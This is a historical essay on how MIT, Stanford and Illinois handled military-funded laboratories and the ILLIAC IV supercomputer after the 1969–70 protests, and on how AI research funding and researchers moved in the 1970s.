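In October 1969 MIT's faculty voted 450 to 11 to try the panel's plan. Johnson announced that MIT would not renew the Instrumentation Laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense*. He warned that MIT might have to cut its ties with the laboratories if it couldn't find enough money for civilian work. Administrators agreed that the money would have to come from Washington, where the Nixon administration was trying to cut the budget.

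The executive committee of MIT's governing board then adopted a policy based on the panel's advice. MIT would take on no new obligations to design and develop systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", but it could still advance technology with defense applications. Johnson made the 1969–70 academic year a trial of whether the two laboratories could serve their sponsors under this policy. A committee under the chemist John Sheehan, nicknamed the "Morals Committee", reviewed each new proposal.

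Draper opposed the policy. He told reporters that he had no objection to a laboratory for urban problems, but asked "why tear down what we've already built up?" He predicted that researchers would leave MIT for better-paid work because there was too little money for civilian projects. The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* gives the Pentagon's share of his laboratory's budget as about $27 million a year, or half. Draper told The New York Times, "I was fired," although the Crimson reported that he had retired.

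Johnson replaced him with Charles Miller, a civil engineer who had applied computers to urban problems. Protesters soon obtained a private memo in which Miller doubted the plan. The Ford Foundation was about to give $1 million to help convert the special laboratories, while MIT's existing center for civilian research, the Urban Systems Laboratory, was $500,000 short. Miller thought it would be a mistake to neglect that center while giving "a misleading illusion of 'converting' the I-lab". Sternhell, in *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC*, reported that the November Action Coalition, a group of radical organizations, called the memo proof of fraud. Miller said they had misread it and that there was more than one way to achieve conversion.

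The size of the grant supports the protesters' suspicion that conversion wasn't a serious prospect, whatever Miller intended. The Instrumentation Laboratory was spending about $50 million a year, so the grant would have paid for roughly a week of its work. The November Action Coalition organized demonstrations at the laboratory in early November. Protesters tried to block its entrances, but the Cambridge police cleared the streets and the laboratory reopened by 9:45 that morning.

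Both laboratories found some civilian projects. MIT's *Report of the President 1971* (1972) lists an oceanography experiment at Draper for the NSF, a study of factory control for the Italian carmaker Fiat, and about four senior staff working full-time on clinical research. Lincoln's group on air traffic control grew from 10 people to 28 in a year, with civilian agencies paying about half the cost. The federal health department roughly doubled its funding for Lincoln's research on computer-guided medical care. Lincoln's civilian programs together still made up "a small fraction" of its work. The laboratory's director, Gerald Dinneen, pointed out that civilian agencies' research budgets hadn't grown enough to offset the cuts in defense funding.

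### Why MIT kept Lincoln

On May 20, 1970, Johnson announced that MIT would separate from the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, and keep Lincoln Laboratory. Lincoln's programs complied with the new policy, but Draper's didn't.

Under the policy, whether a project was allowed depended on how close it came to a finished weapon. As the Navy's "design agent" for submarine-launched missiles, Draper designed the guidance system, built prototypes for test flights, approved the drawings that manufacturers would use and supported the system in service. The Navy wanted a single organization to be responsible from the first concept to deployment, so Draper could hardly have stopped partway through development. MIT delayed Draper's proposal to design the guidance for the next missile, Trident I, because it might violate the policy.

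Lincoln usually produced techniques and experimental equipment. For example, it built test satellites for military communications and used radar to study how to tell a warhead from a decoy as both fell through the atmosphere.

The rule was not based on how much a laboratory contributed to the Vietnam War. Lincoln had developed a radar that could detect Viet Cong fighters through jungle foliage, whereas Poseidon was a nuclear deterrent against the Soviet Union. A student who objected mainly to the war might reasonably have chosen to separate Lincoln first.

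The policy made more sense as a response to concern about what MIT appeared to endorse. In *A Report from the Front* (1973), the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks asked whether work on multiple-warhead missiles implied that the university approved of their eventual deployment. That concern was weaker for a radar technique with many possible uses.

MIT may also have kept Lincoln because it was in suburban Lexington, while Draper's buildings were in Cambridge, close to the campus and easy to picket. Another possible reason is that separating both laboratories would have cost MIT the overhead payments on most of its research. The board that planned Draper's separation made avoiding "a potentially critical financial impact" on MIT one of its three objectives.

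Draper's separation took another three years. The board considered selling the laboratory to its employees or to a defense contractor, and in 1971 decided to make it an independent nonprofit corporation. The laboratory owned little of value except the skills of its staff, and the government valued it as an adviser with no profit at stake. Albert Hill, MIT's vice president for research, led the separation. Draper himself returned as the laboratory's president during the transition, and Robert Duffy, a retiring Air Force general, prepared to succeed him.

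The separation also needed the DoD's consent, because every government contract was with MIT. John Foster, the DoD research director who had argued with Mansfield over basic research, was the main official who helped secure it. The government transferred all the contracts, and the laboratory became independent on July 1, 1973. Foster later joined its board.

### Stanford sells its research institute

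Stanford's trustees founded SRI in 1946 to do research for Western industry. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) describes how SRI turned to the military after commercial clients didn't bring in enough money and Stanford advanced about $600,000 to keep the institute going. A new director sought defense contracts, and SRI's revenue rose from $2 million to $10 million in a few years. By 1969 it held $28.7 million in military contracts, about half its revenue and well above the $16.4 million held by the university itself. The work included studies of chemical weapons, land reform in Vietnam and counterinsurgency surveillance in Thailand.

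In October 1968, two days after Students for a Democratic Society demanded that Stanford get out of Southeast Asia, the acting president announced a committee on the university's relationship with SRI. Its report the following April offered the trustees three courses:

- The majority would sell SRI to itself, with a contract forbidding "morally offensive" research such as chemical weapons and counterinsurgency.
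- Some members thought such a ban was too vague to enforce. They would sell for the best price and spend the money where it would do the most good.
- A radical minority would have Stanford take control of SRI and redirect its research.

On April 9, 1969, before the trustees had decided, students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, the campus building that housed most of Stanford's classified research. They set up a childcare center and a bookstore, and used the laboratory's print shop to publish what they learned about its contracts. They left after nine days, when Stanford's president threatened to suspend them.

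About 8,000 people then attended an outdoor meeting and voted overwhelmingly to commend the occupiers for drawing attention to the research. On April 24 the academic senate adopted rules that effectively ended classified research on campus.

On May 13, the trustees announced that they would sell SRI without restrictions. They hoped that it would pay more attention to social problems on its own. They argued that restrictions would cripple a first-rate research organization, and that a merger with the university would go against the wishes of SRI's staff and commit Stanford to contract research on a scale "completely foreign to our concept of an educational institution of high quality". A poll of SRI's employees had found little support for limits on their contracts and considerable support for leaving the university.

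Students blocked the entrance to a building where SRI did counterinsurgency research, and the police drove them back to campus with clubs and tear gas. SRI closed the building by the fall. In January 1970 the trustees published the terms of the sale, under which Stanford would give up control of a large military contractor. SRI would pay Stanford 1 percent of its gross operating revenue until the total reached $25 million. At its 1969 revenue of $58 million, SRI would have paid $580,000 a year and taken more than 40 years to pay in full.

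### Where Stanford's classified contracts went

Stanford's ban on classified research affected about $2 million of contracts at its electronics laboratories. The Systems Techniques Laboratory, one of the protesters' main targets, closed in 1969. Twenty-five of its staff moved to SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them, along with $300,000 in overhead payments that Stanford had been receiving. Six others went into business for themselves.

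If the $800,000 was part of the $2 million, about two-fifths of the classified work that Stanford gave up went to the institute it was selling. The rest is harder to trace, but some of it may have ended, gone to private firms or continued on campus in unclassified form. The students who surveyed Stanford's DoD contracts in February 1971 found $14.1 million, about $2.3 million less than the 1969 figure. That is roughly the drop to expect if the ban removed the classified contracts and little else, although the two totals may not count quite the same things.

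### Other laboratories

Some military research organizations had separated from universities and companies before the campus protests, for other reasons. The RAND Corporation, an Air Force think tank, began inside the Douglas Aircraft company and became independent in 1948 because rival manufacturers suspected a conflict of interest. Its main contract was still with the Air Force. The University of Chicago gave up the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory at the end of the Second World War. *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1995) describes both cases.

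Cornell University also sold part of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, during the years of the protests, but it is unclear how much protest had to do with the decision. The Curtiss-Wright aircraft company had donated its research laboratory there to Cornell after World War II. Invention & Technology's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory (Calspan)* credits the site with testing nearly every American military aircraft since 1945. Cornell was trying to sell the laboratory by the fall of 1969, but New York's attorney general sued to stop the sale because the buyer was a profit-making company. In 1972 Cornell sold shares to the public instead and kept a majority, according to Calspan, the laboratory's new name.

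| Laboratory | University | Date | New owner | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Research Institute | Stanford | 1970 | Independent nonprofit | Contract research, with no limits on military work |
| Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory | Cornell | 1972 | Public shareholders, with Cornell keeping a majority | Wind-tunnel and flight testing, including military aircraft |
| Draper Laboratory | MIT | 1973 | Independent nonprofit | Guidance for nuclear missiles, spacecraft and submarines |

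Some laboratories on MIT's campus stayed part of the university but changed sponsors. The NSF replaced the Air Force as the main supporter of the National Magnet Laboratory in July 1971, but at first provided barely enough money to keep it running. ARPA was also handing the NSF its materials research centers, which were at MIT and 11 other universities. These laboratories did basic research that the NSF already considered its job. No civilian agency had a similar need for missile guidance. NASA came closest, but it was winding down Apollo.

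### Did the military work shrink?

Draper's military work continued and then grew, although the laboratory shrank before it became independent. In 1970–71 its spending fell by about 8 percent, to $46 million, and its workforce by about 10 percent, to 1,714 people including students, at least partly because of cuts in NASA's funding. In 1971, while Draper was still formally a division of MIT, the Navy gave it overall responsibility for the guidance of Trident I, the project that MIT had hesitated over. The Navy deployed the missile in 1979.

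Draper also developed the guidance unit that the Air Force chose for the MX missile, later renamed Peacekeeper, which could carry up to 10 warheads. In 1983 Draper began full-scale development of guidance for Trident II. Morgan and colleagues report that the laboratory's size and revenue grew through the 1970s and into the 1980s, despite predictions that it wouldn't survive. By 1988 it had just over 2,000 full-time employees.

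Morgan's co-author Joseph O'Connor helped plan the separation, so the book may present independence too favorably. But a less friendly account, Wiltshire's 1980 Harvard Crimson article *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, supports the book on the missiles. It quotes the laboratory's annual report as saying that its "principal endeavor" was still guidance for strategic weapons. A third of the laboratory's directors had ties to MIT, and more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in the previous year.

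The end of the Cold War shrank Draper, which the protests had not done. As Trident II development wound down and the defense budget fell, the laboratory cut its workforce to 1,104 by 1995. Even then the Navy remained its main sponsor. *DoD Awards $196M to Draper* (2006) reports a single Navy contract worth $195.8 million to upgrade and repair Trident II guidance systems. At the time of the protests, the whole Pentagon had paid the laboratory about $27 million in a year. Consumer prices had risen more than fivefold since then, and the contract may have covered several years, so the two figures do not show how much the military work grew in real terms, only that it continued. In Draper's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023), the laboratory's chief executive wrote, "National security is our mission."

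The evidence that SRI's military work continued after it left Stanford is clearer than the evidence that the work grew. SRI left with its military contracts intact, no restrictions on new ones, and the staff and contracts it had gained from the Systems Techniques Laboratory.

Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT kept, grew the most. Its spending fell from about $64 million in fiscal 1970 to $59 million in 1971, but MIT expected it to reach $70 million in 1972. By the mid-1980s the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's program to shoot down ballistic missiles, was paying for a major fraction of its work, a committee reported in MIT News. About 4,500 MIT employees worked there in fiscal 2025, and the DoD provided 90 percent of the money, according to MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory*. MIT says the laboratory does $1.5 billion of national security research a year, nearly three times its 1970 spending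 after adjusting for inflation.

Both the laboratory that MIT kept and the one it gave up continued to do mostly military work. Separation changed who was responsible for that work, and the amount seems to have depended on what the DoD wanted to buy.

### Would conversion have worked better?

The protesters who wanted conversion cared about what the laboratories built, and they had expected the weapons work to continue under a new owner. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week Eight Reading Guide* (2019) notes that the Science Action Coordinating Committee had asked MIT either to convert its laboratories or to divest them, so separation met one version of the group's demand. But radicals at both universities saw it as a way for administrators to end the dispute while the research continued.

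Two student members of Stanford's committee, Ann Bauer and Harry Cleaver, made the fullest case for conversion in a dissenting report. The trustees elected SRI's directors and could dissolve the institute, so in principle they could also change its work. Bauer and Cleaver argued that the committee's search for feasible options had hidden the real conflict, between students and faculty on one side and trustees with business interests on the other. They also wrote that SRI's early studies of wartime mobilization had helped create the demand for military research that the institute met, and that its board included executives from the aerospace firms that benefited.

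Their opponents' best reply was that a university could give orders to a laboratory's managers but couldn't make the staff stay or sponsors pay for something else. SRI's employees found the proposal for an oversight committee insulting, and they could take their skills and often their contracts elsewhere, as the 25 people from the Systems Techniques Laboratory did. In April 1969, though, one employee wrote to SRI's president that the students "deserve our respect", according to A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*, a collection of documents from the Stanford protests.

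The weapons work survived separation, as the radicals had expected, and civilian money never arrived on the scale conversion needed, as Draper had expected. One year with a $1 million grant was hardly a fair test of conversion. Lincoln is a longer but imperfect test, because MIT wanted more civilian work there but never tried to end the military programs. MIT could refuse projects at Lincoln, yet more than fifty years later the DoD still pays for nearly all of them. Conversion would probably have needed a civilian customer as large and patient as the Navy, and neither the universities nor the protesters could provide one.

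Separation also reduced the protesters' influence. After 1973 a group called Ailanthus picketed Draper regularly, but MIT's president could no longer cancel a contract there. In 1983 activists turned to the city's voters with a ballot measure to make Cambridge a nuclear-free zone, which would have threatened Draper's missile work. Draper's supporters ran a professional campaign with money from around the country, and argued that the measure would let officials restrict research. Voters rejected it by 60 percent to 40, though many people had expected it to pass easily.

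## Why was the ILLIAC IV supercomputer not installed at Illinois?

Protest was probably the immediate reason that ARPA sent the ILLIAC IV supercomputer to a NASA center in California instead of the University of Illinois, which had designed it and prepared a building for it. But ARPA also wanted to use the machine for secret work, which would have been hard to do at Illinois even without protests. Unlike the laboratories that MIT and Stanford gave up, the ILLIAC IV was a single machine that its manufacturer had not yet delivered, so ARPA could send it somewhere else.

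### The machine and its sponsor

Daniel Slotnick, a mathematician who had designed computers similar to the ILLIAC IV at the Westinghouse company, joined the Illinois faculty in 1965. Most computers then did one calculation at a time. The ILLIAC IV had 64 processing elements, each with its own memory. A single control unit sent the same instruction to every element at once, and each element applied it to different data.

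Hord (1982), in *The ILLIAC IV*, explains the advantage with an example from the stock market. Sixty-four mathematicians can't work out one company's price-earnings ratio any faster than one can, but they can find the average ratio for the whole New York Stock Exchange much faster, because each can take different companies. Many scientific problems, such as the flow of air over a wing, divide up in the same way.

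Engineers call this design "single instruction, multiple data". The graphics processors that companies now use to train AI models rely on the same principle. *It didnt make weather* (Brennek, 2026) calls the line of descent direct but very slow, though "direct" may be too strong, since graphics chips were developed mainly to draw images. The ILLIAC IV itself did little that anyone would call AI. The closest was image processing, such as finding straight lines in a picture.

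ARPA paid for the project through the Air Force. In his 1982 memoir, quoted in Eric Gilliam's history of ARPA's parallel computers, Slotnick says that Ivan Sutherland, then head of ARPA's computing office, proposed a small trial study. Slotnick, whose Westinghouse project had collapsed after its main supporter at the DoD died in an accident, "absolutely refused" and asked for a $10 million contract, with $2 million at the outset. Sutherland agreed. The university would design the machine and write most of its software, and the Burroughs Corporation would build it in Paoli, Pennsylvania.

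The DoD had military uses in mind for the ILLIAC IV from the start, including missile defense, anti-submarine warfare and code-breaking. DoD planners also hoped to use it for research on climate, economics and fluid flow.

### The protests and attacks of 1970

On January 6, 1970, the student newspaper, The Daily Illini, ran the headline "Department of Defense to employ UI computer for nuclear weaponry". According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Birth of the Computer Age at Illinois*, the department was to get two-thirds of the machine's time. The headline may have exaggerated the nuclear part, since Gilliam mentions calculating the effects of nuclear weapons among the intended uses, but not designing weapons.

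The story appeared seven weeks after the Mansfield Amendment became law, when DoD agencies were under pressure to show that their research had military value. In a 1976 article on the project, reprinted by Hord, Howard Falk called the news "explosive" and wrote that a confrontation over military research at Illinois was already close.

Violence on the campus that spring went well beyond the computer:

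- On February 24 a firebomb hit a lounge that the military's officer-training program used, according to Brennek, in *ILLIAC IV at NASA Ames Research Center, 1972-1981*, a set of research notes that cites the university library.
- On March 1 a man told a librarian in Altgeld Hall that there were bottles of what looked like gasoline in a nearby classroom. The librarian and a student stopped the attempted firebombing, as Wilson (2021) recounts in *Alumnae recall tense times on campus during the Vietnam War*.
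- The same month, a rally against recruiters from General Electric ended with smashed windows and blocked streets, according to the University of Illinois Library's *Academic Freedom and Free Speech at U of I*.

The protests against the computer peaked on May 9, five days after National Guard troops killed four students at Kent State University in Ohio. Students declared a day of "Illiaction" and marched to the unfinished building where the university planned to house the machine. The ILLIAC IV itself was still in Pennsylvania, so the protesters could not have damaged it.

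The worst attack on a campus research site came on August 24, when a truck bomb wrecked Sterling Hall, the University of Wisconsin building that housed the Army Mathematics Research Center. The bomb killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist who was working overnight on an experiment, and injured three other people. Slotnick had already begun to worry that radicals would attack the ILLIAC IV, and the bombing made that danger hard to dismiss.

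### Who decided, and why

In January 1971 ARPA decided to send the ILLIAC IV to NASA's Ames Research Center, south of San Francisco. The University Archives says that protests led to the move, and the Computer History Museum's *ILLIAC IV Processing Element* says the move was meant to avoid turmoil on campus. A 1998 student-press article that Thelen reprints in *ILLIAC IV* says the university backed out. But Gilliam's history and Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office at the time, describe the decision as ARPA's.

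Roberts told Falk that the decision was mainly about finding the best people to operate the machine. He said university staff were "unwilling to look at some kinds of problems", perhaps classified ones or ones that were "just sensitive". He also doubted that a university was the right organization to run such a large operation. He was speaking several years later, and an official might prefer to remember a management decision rather than a retreat from protesters. Still, other evidence supports both of his reasons.

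Illinois could hardly have offered the secrecy that ARPA wanted. Slotnick had come to oppose classified work on the machine and announced that all its results would be public as long as it was on university grounds. Since two-thirds of its time was to go to the DoD, this would have caused a conflict sooner or later. Day (2012), in *Hesitating to disagree*, a message to an internet history mailing list, found it "wonderfully ironic" that people wanted the machine out of Illinois for fear of classified research, because nobody could have secured the Illinois building well enough for such research, whereas Ames could be secured and did do classified work. Day's memory isn't perfect, since he also wrote that the machine never joined the ARPA network, and Hord describes users reaching it that way. But the point about security fits what the government did. Ames was on a Navy airfield guarded by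 Marines, and Falk describes officials as increasingly determined to keep the machine in a secure place away from any campus.

Roberts doubted the university's ability to manage the project partly because of its rising cost. In February 1966 the estimate was just over $8 million for 256 processing elements. By January 1970 it had passed $24 million, and by April 1972 it was $31 million for only 64 elements, about 15 times the original cost per element.

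Protest can't explain much of this increase, because about 70 percent of it had happened by the month of the newspaper story. Texas Instruments failed to produce the advanced circuits it had promised, which Slotnick said delayed the project by more than a year and added $4 million to its cost. Burroughs then couldn't make its new type of memory work in the redesigned machine, which added another year and $2 million. Slotnick put most of the blame for the overruns on Burroughs, whose contract covered its costs plus a fixed fee. Burroughs considered the project "hairy" and was trying not to lose money on it. Falk thought the university's managers had no clear idea of what industrial manufacturing would cost.

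Yet the overruns are a weak explanation for the move. Sending the machine to California saved no obvious money, since Illinois had prepared a building and Ames had to write new system software. ARPA also knew about the worst of the delays by 1969, when it cut the machine to a quarter of its planned size, and still planned to install it at Illinois. The main things that changed over the next year were the protests, the Wisconsin bombing and the public argument about secret work. This timing is the best reason to think protest triggered the decision. Gilliam adds that the move may have come earlier in the machine's development than ARPA would have liked.

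The cost and the delays had less direct effects. Slotnick believed ARPA could justify the rising cost only by finding more users, which made it more important to connect the machine to the ARPA network. Once people could use it remotely, its location mattered less. The delays also made the move easier, because on the original schedule Burroughs would have delivered the machine in early 1970, during the protests, and ARPA would have had to take it apart to move it.

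ARPA also had an offer from NASA's Ames center to host the machine. NASA's history of Ames, quoted in Brennek's notes, says the center's director, Hans Mark, heard from the physicist Edward Teller that the machine "was in play". Mark sent two senior colleagues to negotiate. They promised ARPA that Ames would get the machine working and earn a return on the $31 million by using it to simulate airflow around aircraft. Without that offer, ARPA might have had to choose between a nervous campus and a military site less interested in the science.

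Relations within the university were also strained. The project was spending about $1 million a month, and Gilliam describes growing tension between Slotnick and faculty who weren't involved. The university moved the project out of its academic department and into a separate center before ARPA took the machine away. If the campus had been calm, the university might therefore have kept the machine for a while, but probably not on the terms ARPA wanted.

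### Three years before it worked

Burroughs delivered the ILLIAC IV to Ames in April 1972, but it did not work reliably until late 1975. By the summer of 1973 it usually followed its instructions in the right order but only occasionally gave correct answers. Some programmers split the machine into three groups of 21 processing elements, ran the same problem on each, and accepted a result if two groups agreed. If no two agreed, the program went back and tried again, sometimes dozens of times.

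In June 1975 engineers began four months of repairs. They found thousands of manufacturing faults and replaced 110,000 unreliable resistors. Ames declared the machine operational that November, meaning users could count on it for at least 60 hours a week. It never reached Slotnick's original goal of a billion operations a second. Hord puts its top speed at about 300 million, while Gilliam says it achieved a twentieth of the goal. It was still the fastest computer in the world for some kinds of problem.

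These faults came from the circuits and the manufacturing, so the machine would have had most of them at Illinois too. But the move added work, because Ames used different computer models in place of the Burroughs machine meant to connect the ILLIAC IV to its users. This made much of the existing system software useless.

### Did the work become more military?

The machine's work became more secret at first and more civilian later. According to Hord's book, as quoted in Brennek's notes, a classified experiment for ARPA's Tactical Technology Office used almost all of the machine's time from November 1975 to October 1976. Ames built a special high-speed link that allowed users to process classified data. Slotnick's rule would have barred this experiment at Illinois.

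Falk's October 1976 article describes a more mixed set of users, with NASA's air flow calculations taking about 20 percent of the time and a varied, "often anonymous" group using the rest. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, NASA was a minority user of a machine in its own building.

ARPA also used the ILLIAC IV to study how to tell earthquakes from underground nuclear explosions. This military work had an arms-control purpose, since it would help the United States check whether other countries were obeying limits on nuclear tests. Civilian projects included processing satellite images of the Earth and simulating galaxies.

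ARPA's agreement with NASA expired in 1979, leaving NASA solely responsible for the machine. By then its most important use was simulating wind tunnels for aircraft design. NASA switched it off in September 1981. The move made secret work possible, but it's hard to argue that it made the machine's work more military over its whole life, since the original plan had already given the DoD two-thirds of the time.

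### What Illinois lost

Illinois lost the machine but kept many of the people and much of the research. Slotnick stayed on the faculty. His colleague David Kuck stopped working full-time on the ILLIAC IV in 1968, but he and his students continued to study how to program parallel computers. Falk reports that their work influenced research at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. In 1972, Slotnick's team still expected that they and researchers across the country would use the ILLIAC IV over the ARPA network (Bouknight, 1972).

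The software did less well. Illinois had put about a dozen person-years into an operating system and two programming languages. Ames wrote its own language for air-flow problems in about two person-years, but in 1976 many outside users still preferred GLYPNIR, one of the Illinois languages.

The jobs of running the machine went to California, where the institute that ARPA and NASA set up to operate it eventually had a staff of about 85. Gene Wagenbreth, a programmer who reportedly moved there from Illinois, recalled on Thelen's page that his colleagues included John Warnock, who later co-founded Adobe.

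The building Illinois built for the project later went to its astronomy department. The university became home to a national supercomputing center in 1986, this time funded by the NSF.

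## Did the AI laboratories and their researchers move?

The AI laboratories mostly stayed where they were. At the end of the 1970s, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon still had the AI groups they had in 1968, and ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972, was still the field's main funder. The fourth group, at SRI, changed owners only because Stanford gave up the whole institute.

People moved more than laboratories did. The best-known move was to the research center that Xerox opened in Palo Alto, California, in 1970. Xerox's own plans and the failure of a small computer company explain that move better than the Mansfield Amendment, the cause given in popular accounts. Government money also shifted from basic toward applied research and, in some new projects, from universities to contractors.

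### The four AI groups

| Group | Location | Owner | Main funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Rented space next to the campus | MIT | ARPA |
| Stanford AI Laboratory | Stanford | Stanford | ARPA, with some NASA money |
| Carnegie Mellon | Same university, but moved out of the business school | Carnegie Mellon | ARPA |
| SRI's AI center | SRI | Stanford until 1970, then SRI as an independent nonprofit | ARPA, with less for robotics after 1973 |

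MIT's computing researchers worked just outside the campus, but protest doesn't seem to be the reason. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Butler Lampson* (2023), the Turing Award-winning computer scientist recalled that Project MAC rented space across the street from MIT from the late 1960s through the 1970s. MIT didn't construct a building for computing until the Stata Center, decades later. Bell Laboratories, one of Project MAC's partners, did withdraw in 1969, when it realized that the project's new time-sharing system was still years from being a commercial product.

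Carnegie Mellon's AI work stayed at the university but moved out of the business school, where Newell and Simon had started it. With ARPA's support, it grew into a separate department and later a college. The National Research Council quotes Newell's recollection that support on this scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

Stanford had some civilian money for AI before the Mansfield Amendment. In 1965 researchers there began DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. NASA helped pay for the early work because it expected to land unmanned spacecraft on other planets. ARPA later supported DENDRAL as well, so NASA's grant added to the military money rather than replacing it.

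SRI's AI center probably lost the most. The loss came after 1973, when a British report and then an American panel criticized AI research and ARPA shifted money out of robotics, SRI's specialty. SRI's separation from Stanford wasn't the reason, since the center still won ARPA contracts after 1970, including a large one for speech-understanding research. Some people in the field doubted that the British report mattered. Saul Amarel, who later ran IPTO, said "it didn't affect this country".

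For the three universities, the best evidence is the National Research Council's statement that ARPA's AI money "did not cease or even diminish much". The Council's history doesn't give yearly amounts for each university, and it relies mostly on published accounts and interviews with the leaders of AI centers. The Council could have missed a modest cut, but probably not the loss of a main sponsor.

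The list of leading universities had changed before the funding limits. Lampson named Harvard, Illinois, UCLA and MIT as the pioneers of American academic computing and said that only MIT was still a leader in the 1960s, when Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon became leaders too. He suspected that MIT had stayed a leader because of SAGE, the air-defense network. Computers were then so expensive that most universities struggled to keep building them, and SAGE gave MIT a reason to continue.

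### IPTO's budget and AI's share

IPTO's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $15 million in 1965 and $23 million in 1970. After inflation, it about doubled from 1962 to 1970. By 1970 IPTO paid for most of the DoD's basic research in computing and about half of its applied research. The 1962 and 1970 budget figures come from Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill's history of the office, which the National Research Council cites.

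AI's share is harder to establish, because IPTO didn't have a formal AI program until Lawrence Roberts became director in 1969. The best figure for the 1960s is MIT's, about $770,000 a year. Under Roberts, AI had its own budget line, which made it easier for the DoD and Congress to question.

In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to a program to build computers that could understand continuous speech. The yearly amount was about an eighth of IPTO's entire 1970 budget and went to a single branch of AI, so the field as a whole must have received a good deal more. Totals for all federal AI research are available from 1984, when ARPA provided about $78 million of the $106 million total, including money for a large new program of applied research.

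The speech program also shows where new money was going. The main contracts went to five organizations:

- Carnegie Mellon
- SRI
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- System Development Corporation, which had split off from the RAND Corporation
- Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Only Carnegie Mellon was an ordinary university group. IPTO was also spending heavily on the ILLIAC IV and the ARPA network, whose main contractors, Burroughs and BBN, were companies. The older AI groups could therefore keep their funding while most of the new money went elsewhere.

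### Did computing escape the cuts?

DoD funding for university computing research seems to have fallen less than its funding for university research as a whole, but funding for basic research in computing did shrink. The National Research Council reports that combined DoD funding for mathematics and computer science reached a two-decade low in 1975. Mathematics, which had lost projects in the 1970 review, probably accounted for some of that decline. But IPTO's basic research budget also fell during the 1970s, and Robert Kahn made restoring it one of his main goals when he took over the office in 1979.

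IPTO at first funded only basic research, but by the early 1970s more than half of its spending was on applied research in category 6.2, exploratory development, which also accounted for most of its growth after 1971. Part of this shift may have been a change of label, with laboratories keeping the same money for much the same work. Some program managers thought the Mansfield Amendment only required them to rewrite project descriptions with more emphasis on applications, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right.

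Consistent federal statistics on computer science start only in 1976, after the fall was steepest. *Federal Support for Research Infrastructure*, a chapter of the National Research Council's history, puts federal spending on computer science research in 1976 at $180 million in 1995 dollars, of which only $65 million went to basic research. From 1976 to 1995, the DoD provided about 60 percent of federal money for computer science research and the NSF about 20 percent.

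The NSF had a larger role in basic research. Flamm's *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* uses NSF data to show that the DoD paid for more than half of federal basic research in computing in the early 1970s, and as much as 80 percent of applied research. From 1976 the NSF generally spent at least as much as the DoD on basic research.

The National Research Council attributes part of this change to the Mansfield Amendment, which it says caused the DoD to transfer several basic computing programs to the NSF. This is plausible for some programs but can't explain the whole shift. ARPA didn't drop a single project in its 1970 review, and Congress relaxed the test that October. The law may have mattered more as a warning, since managers who expected Congress to ask about military uses had good reason to put new money into applied work.

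Computing did better than electrical engineering, the field closest to it. Federal research funding for electrical engineering fell from $1.1 billion in 1972 to less than $800 million in 1976, in 1995 dollars. The number of computer science departments in the United States and Canada that awarded PhDs grew from 6 in 1965 to 56 in 1975. Rising demand from students must explain some of that growth. But according to the National Research Council, federal agencies had been paying for about 70 percent of university research in computer science since 1973, so the expansion would have been very difficult if federal support had collapsed.

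The lean years may have had a delayed effect on the number of new computer science PhDs. That number leveled off between 1976 and 1982, when many students who had started in the early and mid-1970s would have been finishing. Changes in students' interests or the job market could also explain the pause.

### Why Xerox opened a research center

Robert Taylor, who had run IPTO, recruited the young researchers he had funded there to a new Xerox laboratory, but Xerox had its own reason to open it. A book passage on Douban, a Chinese book-review site, gives the popular version of the story, in which Taylor recruited them because Congress had forced ARPA to crack down on research that had no direct connection to weapons.

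Xerox made copiers and wanted to enter the computer business, so it bought the computer manufacturer Scientific Data Systems (SDS) for $920 million in stock, according to *A History of Silicon Valley*. In IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), Jack Goldman, Xerox's head of research, recalled going straight to the chairman after the purchase and telling him that "we better damned well have a research laboratory!" Xerox had bought SDS by 1969, before the DoD started checking projects against the amendment that December.

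Goldman chose the physicist George Pake to run the center, which opened on July 1, 1970. Pake first expected its computing research to support SDS. *ARPA Does Windows* (Fong, 2001) describes a broader aim of preparing Xerox for "paperless" offices that might need fewer copies. Xerox would have needed computer scientists for either aim, whatever Congress did about military research, so the amendment could at most have made them easier to hire.

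### Who went to Xerox, and why

The center at first had perhaps fewer than 20 staff, and nine of them came from the Berkeley Computer Corporation. The table lists some of the early recruits whose previous jobs are known.

| Recruit | Previous place | Date | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Taylor | University of Utah; ARPA until 1969 | 1970 | Didn't enjoy the job in Utah |
| Butler Lampson, Chuck Thacker, James Mitchell, Peter Deutsch and Dick Shoup | Berkeley Computer Corporation | About 1970–71 | Their company was failing |
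| Alan Kay | Stanford AI Laboratory | Late 1970 | Taylor recruited him |
| Members of the SRI group that developed the computer mouse | SRI | From 1970 | Wanted money and freedom, by one account |
| Gary Starkweather | Xerox's laboratory in Webster, New York | Early 1970s | His manager thought nobody there would listen to his idea for a laser printer |

Taylor says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) Taylor* (2008) that he left ARPA once he knew the ARPA network would work. He also thought nobody should stay long in a job with so much money and so little oversight, because "power corrupts". He then spent a year at the University of Utah combining separate research projects into one laboratory, which "wasn't much fun".

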